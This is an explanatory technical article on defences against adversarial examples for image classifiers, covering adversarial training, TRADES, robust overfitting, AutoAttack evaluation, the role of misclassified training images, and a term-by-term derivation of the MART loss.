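# MART and adversarial weight perturbation: two refinements of adversarial training

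## Adversarial training and the gap between training and test robustness

MART and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) are two methods for training image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly by an attacker to make the classifier get them wrong. Both appeared in 2020 and modify adversarial training, a widely used defence in which a network learns from attacked images in place of clean ones. MART, short for misclassification aware adversarial training, puts extra regularisation on the images that the network already gets wrong. AWP computes each training update at slightly altered values of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Both methods address the poor generalisation of adversarially trained networks, which resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones.

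### What the attacker may do

A classifier takes an image x and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the most probable class. Training adjusts the weights w to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. An adversarial example x' is a version of x, within a small distance ε of it, that an attacker has chosen to raise this loss. The attack succeeds when a wrong class gets the highest score.

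A threat model fixes which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The running example is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Every pixel has three colour values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. The attacker may therefore change every value, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, that researchers choose such limits so that the true label should stay the same. They also concede that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Rotations and colour shifts,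 for instance, fall outside the threat model.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one optimisation problem with another inside it. For n training images x_i with correct labels y_i, a network f_w and a loss ℓ, it is

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

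The inner problem is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the training, which finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every training image, no permitted change to those images could fool the network. But the sum covers only the training set, so a low value does not guarantee robustness on new images.

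Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for networks of useful size, so attacks approximate it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value would raise the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction. In the 2014 experiments, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed more for speed than for finding the best adversarial example.

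Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and corrects its course after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each value to within ε of the original. The search usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on PGD-7 with a step size of 2/255.

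Robustness depends a good deal on the strength of the training attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples at large ε, the network fitted that narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse examples, though they accept that rare, higher maxima could exist.

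For the outer problem, training takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights with the attacked images held fixed. By Danskin's theorem, this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth. The theorem's conditions fail here because common network units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. Each PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training with PGD-10 takes about eleven gradient computations per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

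Adversarial training also lowers natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images a network classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under PGD-20.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) started from that trade-off when they developed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of images on which some permitted attack succeeds, into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a small perturbation can move them across it.

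Their toy example shows why reducing natural error can conflict with reducing robust error. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that learns every strip has zero natural error but 100% robust error, because a perturbation of size ε can always reach a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%. CIFAR-10 photographs are not arranged this way, and the example proves only that a conflict is possible.

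The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\cdot\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and lowering it raises natural accuracy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities p departs from another, q:

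$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it grows when q gives little probability to a class that is likely under p. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. Papers differ on the order in TRADES. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the prediction for the attacked image first, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

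In TRADES, the KL term compares the network's prediction on the clean image with its prediction on the attacked one. Lowering it makes the output smoother around the image and pushes the decision boundary away from it. The term does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

The factor β controls the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues measured a natural accuracy of 91.3% and a PGD-20 accuracy of 26.5% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising β from 1 to 5 thus added about six points of robustness and lost about five of natural accuracy, a much worse trade-off than raising it from 0.1 to 1.

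### Robust overfitting

The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced AWP, gives a typical example using a PreAct ResNet-18, a network closely related to the one above. After 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, here meaning training with cross-entropy on images attacked by PGD-10, the network had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images, a gap of 41 points. Ordinary training on clean images leaves a gap of less than 10 points, according to the same paper.

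Training and test robustness stayed close together for the first hundred epochs, and most of this gap opened afterward. At epoch 100 the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its previous value. Test robustness peaked at epoch 103 and then fell, while training robustness kept rising.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this decline robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, further training lowers robust test accuracy, whereas a gap between training and test accuracy can widen even while both improve. The robust test accuracy of their Wide ResNet, a larger network, fell from 56.8% at its best checkpoint (the saved copy with the highest robust test accuracy) to 48.6% by the end of training. Natural accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so testing only on clean images would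 not have revealed the decline. The same decline appeared on three other datasets, and when they trained with TRADES and with a randomised form of FGSM.

Their remedy was early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last. On the Wide ResNet, this recovers the 8.2 points. Picking the checkpoint by its test score is a mild form of cheating, so they also chose one using 1,000 held-out training images. On a PreAct ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen this way reached 53.1%, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score.

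This simple fix cast doubt on much of the progress claimed for newer methods. The TRADES result of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training, stopped early, reached 57.7% under the same PGD-20 attack. Rice and colleagues describe the two networks as having the same architecture, but they give a depth of 28 layers where Zhang and colleagues give 34, so the one-point difference between 57.7% and 56.6% is not reliable evidence that standard training is better. A new method such as MART or AWP has to beat standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint, because a win over the last checkpoint may show only that the method overfits less.

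Rice and colleagues then tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on the PreAct ResNet-18, each at its best setting. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization penalize large weights. Cutout masks a patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised run added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy under PGD-10.

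| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Semi-supervised data | 52.9% | 59.8% |

(For early stopping, the first column gives the checkpoint that the held-out images selected.)

None of the penalties or augmentations matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak settings didn't prevent overfitting, and strong ones also limited how well the model fit the training data. Combining them with early stopping added at most 0.4 points. Extra data was the exception. Its accuracy reached 59.8% at the best checkpoint, but still varied widely from epoch to epoch late in training.

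With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust test accuracy changed more smoothly but still declined, and its peak was lower. Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy but also overfitted. A later theoretical result partly fits these findings. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that, if the data are clean and well separated, large enough networks exist that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked data. On this analysis, robust overfitting is avoidable, but some generalisation gap is inevitable. The proof constructs these networks by hand, however, so it does not show that gradient descent will find them.

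At around epoch 100, the PreAct ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* had only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Early stopping at that point keeps the gap between training and test robustness small partly because the network has not yet learned very much. A method that let training continue without the fall in test accuracy could do better.

### How far to trust a robust accuracy

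True robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images still classified correctly. A better attack might fool the network on some of these images, so the measured figure is an upper bound that depends on the attack. For example, a single 2017 CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

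Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to two features of ordinary PGD: its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes no prediction, yet on one such network it was enough to make PGD far more effective. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

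- APGD on the cross-entropy is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on the difference of logits ratio uses a loss built from gaps between logits, divided by another such gap, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class, again over nine classes.
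- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The variety of attacks matters because one attack can miss weaknesses that others find. For a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 79.7% under the first attack alone but 40.2% under all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Accuracy fell less for established methods, from 47.0% to 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES, and from 58% to 53.4% for an early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues. The last two results are nearly equal, which supports the case for early stopping, though the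 networks may differ in size.

RobustBench is a public benchmark whose maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks and rank the results by dataset and threat model, with ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. They mark entries that used extra training data and offer many of the networks for download. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because these features tend to obstruct the attacks without adding much real robustness. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. For one network it measured a robust accuracy of 18.5%, which a longer run of Square Attack reduced to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning for such cases, and they publish any lower figure that an outside attack achieves. They also note that a good rank does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers need not keep to the threat model.

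Better measurement still leaves the 41-point gap unexplained. Standard adversarial training counts every training image equally, and TRADES applies the same β to all of them, including images that the network misclassifies before any attack. For those images, the KL term pulls the attacked prediction towards a clean prediction that is already wrong. MART introduces a new loss that makes some examples count more than others. The PreAct ResNet-18 fitted its training attacks less well at epoch 103 than at epoch 200 but did better on new images, so something other than fit to the training data must determine how well the weights generalise. AWP is based on the idea that weights that generalise keep the loss low even when they are slightly perturbed.

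## Which training examples count as misclassified, and why they matter

Researchers usually call an altered image an adversarial example only if the network classified the original correctly. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) still defines the term this way. Adversarial training, however, attacks every training image, including those the network already misclassifies. On these images, the attack can only increase the loss, because there is no correct prediction to change. This mismatch led Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) to ask whether attacked versions of misclassified images matter as much for robustness as those of correctly classified ones. Their paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, introduced MART.

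The min-max problem in adversarial training uses the worst-case loss on each image, which is defined whether or not the network classifies the clean image correctly. Any reason to treat misclassified images differently therefore has to come from experiments.

### Sorting the training images

Let ŷ(x) be the class that the network predicts for an image x. The correctly classified training images, S+, and the misclassified ones, S−, are

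$$S^{+}=\{\,i:\hat y(x_i)=y_i\,\},\qquad S^{-}=\{\,i:\hat y(x_i)\neq y_i\,\}$$

Both sets depend on how the network classifies clean images with its current weights, so images move between them during training. The sizes of the sets also depend on the strength of the training attack. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and counted its mistakes on clean training images. Ordinary training left 0.02% of them misclassified, while adversarial training with attacks limited in ℓ2 (straight-line) distance left 2.8% at ε = 0.25 and 14.0% at ε = 1.

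S− can also become almost empty. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, until it classified over 99% of the clean training images correctly. A method that acts on S− therefore has the most examples to act on early in training, or when the network is too small to fit all the training data.

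Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, divide the images further by what the network predicts after the attack.

| Case | Set | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S+ | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | S+ | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | S− | Wrong | Same wrong class |
| 4 | S− | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 | S− | Wrong | Different wrong class |

Case 1 contains images that the network classifies correctly but that are easily attacked, and these still belong to S+. In case 4, the attack corrects the network's mistake. Gui and colleagues saw this when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a randomised form of FGSM. At epoch 91 the network underwent catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the FGSM-attacked training images rises sharply while robust test accuracy under PGD collapses. From then on, the attack moved most misclassified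 images into their correct class. Training with single-step attacks such as FGSM is prone to this failure, and the result does not show that training with PGD-10 is too.

Misclassified images overlap with hard, atypical and mislabelled ones, but they are not the same. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call an image hard when it has a small margin, meaning that a very small change can make the network misclassify it. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, but many correctly classified images have margins only slightly larger.

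An atypical image looks unlike the rest of its class, such as a photograph of a rare kind of bird. Xu and colleagues identify these images by a memorisation value:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i)=\Pr[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\mid x_i\text{ in training set}]-\Pr[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\mid x_i\text{ left out}]$$

If networks classify an image correctly 90% of the time when trained on it and 30% of the time when trained without it, its memorisation value is 0.6. About 40% of CIFAR-100's training images have a value above 0.15. An atypical image can be in S+ once the network has memorised it. A mislabelled image has the wrong label in the dataset, so a network that "misclassifies" it may have identified the picture correctly.

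### The subset experiment

Wang and colleagues first trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by standard adversarial training, using PGD-10 with ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/4. It classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The remaining 13%, about 6,500 images, became S−. For comparison, they took a subset of the same size from the correctly classified images. They label this subset S+, the same name they use for the full set of correctly classified images.

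They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing how they treated one subset and keeping standard adversarial training for all other images. They measured robust test accuracy under PGD-20 with a step size of ε/10.

| Change in training | Made on S− | Made on S+ |
|---|---|---|
| Use the clean images, with no attack | Robustness drops sharply | Robustness drops slightly |
| Attack with FGSM instead of PGD-10 | Almost no effect | Robustness tends to fall |
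| Keep PGD-10 and add a KL regulariser | Robustness clearly improves | Robustness improves less |

The regulariser is the KL term from TRADES. Wang and colleagues plot robust accuracy over 100 epochs but give no table of final values, so they describe the sizes of these effects only in words.

The MART paper concluded that misclassified images influence robustness more than correctly classified ones, and that for misclassified images the choice of loss matters more than the choice of attack. MART's extra regularisation is based on this conclusion.

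### How far the experiment supports the conclusion

The curves show that images in S− need some perturbation, but that one FGSM step works about as well as ten PGD steps. Leaving these images clean, which amounts to using the weakest possible attack, greatly reduced robustness. One step is probably enough because a misclassified image is already on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so even a weak attack produces an example with a high loss. An image in S+ starts on the correct side, and a weak attack may not push it across.

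A bigger problem is that the comparison between the subsets does not separate misclassification from difficulty. S− contains every image the first network got wrong. S+ is a small part of the images it got right, most of which are presumably easy, and thousands of similar images remain in training to make up for any change. A fairer comparison would be between S− and correctly classified images with very small margins. If those images mattered as much, a loss aimed at misclassified images would miss many important ones. Later methods such as GAIRAT and MAIL instead weight images by their estimated closeness to the boundary.

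The membership of S− was also fixed by the first network's predictions, so an image in it kept its special treatment even after the retrained network had learned to classify it correctly. MART uses the current network's predictions, so the experiment does not test quite the same thing. Gui and colleagues ran a closer test in single-step training of a ResNet-18, updating the sets as the network's predictions changed. Attacking only the correctly classified images gave lower robust accuracy than attacking all of them, which agrees with Wang and colleagues.

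When Gui and colleagues attacked only the misclassified images, robust accuracy was lower still and training was unstable. They take this as a sign that attacked versions of misclassified images do harm. But the misclassified set, S−, is usually the smaller one, and a network trained on few attacked images would probably do badly whichever images they were.

The original result also comes from one small network, one dataset and one attack. PGD-20 can overestimate robustness, and a KL regulariser might make this worse by flattening the loss around each image. Ding and colleagues found that a very flat loss made PGD worse at finding adversarial examples in their own training. But AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by about three points for both standard adversarial training and TRADES, so the KL term does not seem to produce much false robustness by itself.

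### The memorisation objection

A more serious worry is that S− may contain images that a network should not learn too much from. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after giving random labels to 15% of the training images. Ordinary training fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

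Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On CIFAR-10, the training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary network got right had unusually high memorisation values for their class. They also found several mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and neither standard adversarial training nor TRADES fitted any of them. If the 8-layer network behaved similarly, its S− would contain many atypical images and some with wrong labels.

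Adversarial training can still fit bad labels. In that experiment, the network fitted about 8,000 of the 9,000 randomised labels, which made up 15% of MNIST. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that deep networks can memorise adversarial examples even when all the labels are random, although some training methods fail to converge. They also found that memorisation can cause robust overfitting. An image may therefore leave S− during training because the network has memorised it, which is not necessarily an improvement.

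Fitting a wrong label can make a network vulnerable on similar images. If a training image of a cat is labelled as a dog, a network that fits the label has to classify a region around that image as "dog", and an attacker can then alter nearby cat images so that they fall in that region. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, if the data form enough dense clusters and some fraction of labels is wrong, any classifier that fits a large enough training set perfectly is vulnerable across those clusters. In a toy version of MNIST, the adversarial examples gathered around mislabelled training images. Real labelling errors may be less damaging than this suggests, since *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that naturally occurring errors harmed robustness less than uniformly random ones.

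Atypical images can harm adversarial training even when their labels are correct. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on all the typical images of CIFAR-100 plus 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones, then tested them on typical images only. Adding all the atypical images lowered natural accuracy from 92% to 85% and robust accuracy from 52% to 44%. Ordinary training showed no such harm. In one of their examples, a network that memorises an unusual plate that looks like an apple is more likely to confuse plates with apples.

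Training on atypical images also did little for robustness on others like them. During training, natural accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%. The ResNet-18 meanwhile reached about 80% robust accuracy on the atypical images in its training set. Xu and colleagues suggest that one or two examples of a rare type are enough for a model to learn to recognise another, but far too few for it to learn robustness.

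This seems to conflict with the subset experiment, where changes to S− had large effects, but Xu and colleagues removed images, whereas Wang and colleagues kept them and removed only the attack. None of the subset runs left out S− entirely, so the sharp drop could mean either that the network needs robust training on these images or that learning them without an attack damages the boundary around their neighbours. A run without S− would help distinguish these explanations.

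MART is partly protected against wrong labels because its KL regulariser ignores the label, so a wrong one cannot distort it directly. Putting more weight on the cross-entropy for S− would be riskier, since that term pushes the network towards the given label even if it is wrong. Xu and colleagues went further with Benign Adversarial Training, which limits the influence of harmful atypical images while still fitting the useful ones. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, keeps this distinction between harmful and benign atypical images, but a network's mistakes alone are not enough to tell which kind an image is.

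### Three other treatments

Other researchers have changed the attack on misclassified images instead of adding a regulariser. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues proposed two years before MART, does not attack them at all. Its objective is

$$\min_w\ \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_w(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;c\sum_{j\in S^-}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x_j),y_j\big)$$

Here d_w is the margin, d_max is the margin at which MMA stops trying to enlarge it, and c balances the two sums. For a correctly classified image, MMA searches for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then trains the network to lower the loss at that point, which moves the decision boundary away from the image. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so MMA trains on the clean image until the network classifies it correctly.

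Ding and colleagues designed MMA to fix a weakness they saw in using the same ε for every image. When ε exceeds an image's margin, standard adversarial training raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may not grow. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 training images they tracked under ℓ2 attacks, 37.8% ended with margins below 0.05 with standard adversarial training, compared with 20.4% with MMA.

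MMA improved robust accuracy only slightly at the usual ε. In the 2018 MMA paper's ℓ∞ tests, one MMA network reached 47.2% at ε = 8/255, compared with 46.5% for standard adversarial training at that ε. At 16/255 the figures were 18.9% and 12.3%, so MMA helped mainly against attacks larger than those used in standard training.

Wang and colleagues never attacked the images on their fixed list, while MMA starts attacking an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly, so the sharp drop in the subset experiment is not direct evidence against MMA. The single-step run by Gui and colleagues is a closer comparison because it attacked only correctly classified images. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked reduced robustness somewhat in that run.

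Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses milder attacks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full-strength PGD often moves an image deep into the region of another class. Attacked images of one class then mix with clean images of another, and the network has to distort its boundary to fit both. FAT runs PGD only until the network makes a mistake, plus τ further steps. At τ = 0 it leaves an already misclassified image unchanged, and at τ = 1 it moves the image one step.

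The second setting resembles the FGSM run on S−, which barely reduced robustness. The poorer result for FGSM on S+ does not contradict FAT, because FAT keeps attacking a correctly classified image until it crosses the decision boundary or PGD runs out of steps.

In the 2020 tests on a Wide ResNet, FAT reached 89.3% natural accuracy and 46.1% PGD-20 accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Combined with TRADES on a slightly deeper network, it raised natural accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% and lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 56.6% to 56.0%. Its main benefit was higher natural accuracy at about the same robustness. It also saved computation because many attacks stopped early.

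Accuracy aware adversarial training (A3T) reverses the attack on misclassified images. In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) observe that a standard attack pushes such an image further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier labels a point positive when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so it misclassifies the positive point (0.3, 0.3). With ε = 0.1, the standard attack moves this point to (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is higher. A large network may then distort its boundary to fit this one point.

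A3T instead attacks the network's predicted class ŷ. In the example, this moves the point to (0.4, 0.4), which is nearer the boundary and has a lower loss for the true class. Training still uses the true label. For a correctly classified image, the predicted and true classes are the same, so the attack does not change. *RAT* (2025) also uses a reversed adversarial objective, but to help detect a classifier's mistakes. RAT made both correct and incorrect predictions easier to change, which would be a poor result for a defence.

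Altinisik and colleagues compared A3T with a version of MART that uses ordinary cross-entropy as its main loss. They used both to train a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% |
| MART with cross-entropy | 84.2% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
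| A3T | 89.0% | 54.6% | 52.4% |

A3T gained 4.7 points of natural accuracy over this version of MART but lost 1.7 points of robustness at the best checkpoint. The figures for standard training are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so they probably come from an earlier run and are less reliable for comparison. A3T reached 52.1% under AutoAttack, about a point below TRADES.

Altinisik and colleagues also object that KL regularisation reinforces wrong predictions. Their account of the earlier evidence is less convincing. They cite Wang and colleagues as showing that training on attacked versions of misclassified images reduces robustness, but the subset experiment found that robustness fell when those images were left unattacked.

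A3T did not remove robust overfitting. Its accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 2.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 4.1 points for MART with cross-entropy. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of robust overfitting.

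## The MART loss, term by term

MMA, FAT and A3T change the attack on misclassified images. MART runs the same PGD attack on every image and changes the loss that training then lowers. Wang and colleagues derived this loss by first writing down, as a simple count, which errors the network should avoid, and then replacing each part of the count with a smooth function. (The acronym also belongs to an unrelated method for red-teaming language models and to Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit*, a software package for composing attacks.)

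### Counting the errors

An indicator, written 𝟙[·], equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. With ŷ(x) for the class the network predicts, the robust error on the training set is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i')\neq y_i]$$

This is the share of training images for which some permitted change leads to a wrong prediction. A misclassified image always counts as an error, because leaving it unaltered is one of the permitted changes. The network can remove that error only by learning to classify the clean image correctly, along with everything within ε of it. Wang and colleagues thought this might be too hard to achieve directly, so they gave misclassified images a second term:

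$$R^-(x_i)=\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i')\neq y_i]+\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i')]$$

Here x_i' is the image that the attack found. The second indicator is a stability term. It equals 1 if the attack changes the predicted class, so the network can bring it to 0 without learning the correct label.

For a correctly classified image, ŷ(x_i) is the true class y_i. Substituting this into the stability term gives

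$$\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i')]=\mathbb{1}[y_i\neq\hat y(x_i')]$$

which is the adversarial error again. Adding it would count every successful attack on these images twice without bringing in any new information. Wang and colleagues therefore keep only the adversarial error for correctly classified images. They also point to their subset experiment, where a regulariser on correctly classified images helped less.

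Both cases fit into one formula if a third indicator switches the stability term on for misclassified images only:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i')\neq y_i]+\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i')]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big\}$$

The table shows what each combination of predictions adds to this sum.

| Clean image | Attacked image | Adversarial error | Extra term | Total |
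|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Same wrong class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Different wrong class | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect attack would never produce the last row, since it could leave the image unchanged, but PGD sometimes does. The table also shows a weakness in the derivation. When the clean prediction is wrong, an attacked image receives the same penalty whether it is classified correctly or given the same wrong class as the clean image. The derivation therefore rewards stable predictions even when they are consistently wrong, and so does the final loss.

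### Replacing the indicators

Indicators jump between 0 and 1 and are flat elsewhere, so their gradients can't guide training. MART replaces each of the three indicators with a function of the network's probabilities, where p_k(x) is the probability of class k.

The adversarial error becomes the boosted cross-entropy, or BCE:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)=-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big)$$

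The first part of the boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is the ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second, which Wang and colleagues call a margin term, grows with the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class. BCE therefore penalises probability concentrated on one wrong class more than the same probability spread over several. For example, two attacked images might both get a probability of 0.40 for the true class, and so a cross-entropy of 0.92. If the remaining probability splits into 0.30 and 0.30, the network classifies the image correctly and the margin term is 0.36. If it splits into 0.55 and 0.05, the network misclassifies the image and the margin term is 0.80.

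The margin term never exceeds the cross-entropy, because one minus the largest wrong-class probability is at least p_y. BCE therefore lies between one and two times the cross-entropy. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes MART as widening the margin between the top prediction and the second-best candidate. This is accurate only when the attacked image is correctly classified, because otherwise the top prediction is a wrong class, and minimizing BCE lowers that class's probability.

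Wang and colleagues justify BCE by arguing that attacked images make the decision boundary more complicated and so require a stronger classifier. They cite Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust training benefits from larger networks. That finding only loosely supports BCE, since a steeper loss does not give a network more capacity. The real support is experimental. Wang and colleagues call BCE "just a simple boost" and expect that other boosted losses could work too. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) later uses BCE unchanged on attacked images, while *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) replaces it in MART with a new margin loss.

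For the stability term, MART uses the same KL divergence as TRADES, with the clean prediction as the first argument. This is stricter than the indicator it replaces. If an attack lowers the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the predicted class, the indicator stays at 0 but the KL divergence rises.

The third indicator marks an image as misclassified. MART replaces it with the soft weight 1 − p_y(x), computed on the clean image. If the network gives the true class a probability of 95%, the weight is 0.05, and if it gives the true class 5%, the weight is 0.95. MMA instead makes a hard split between correctly classified and misclassified images.

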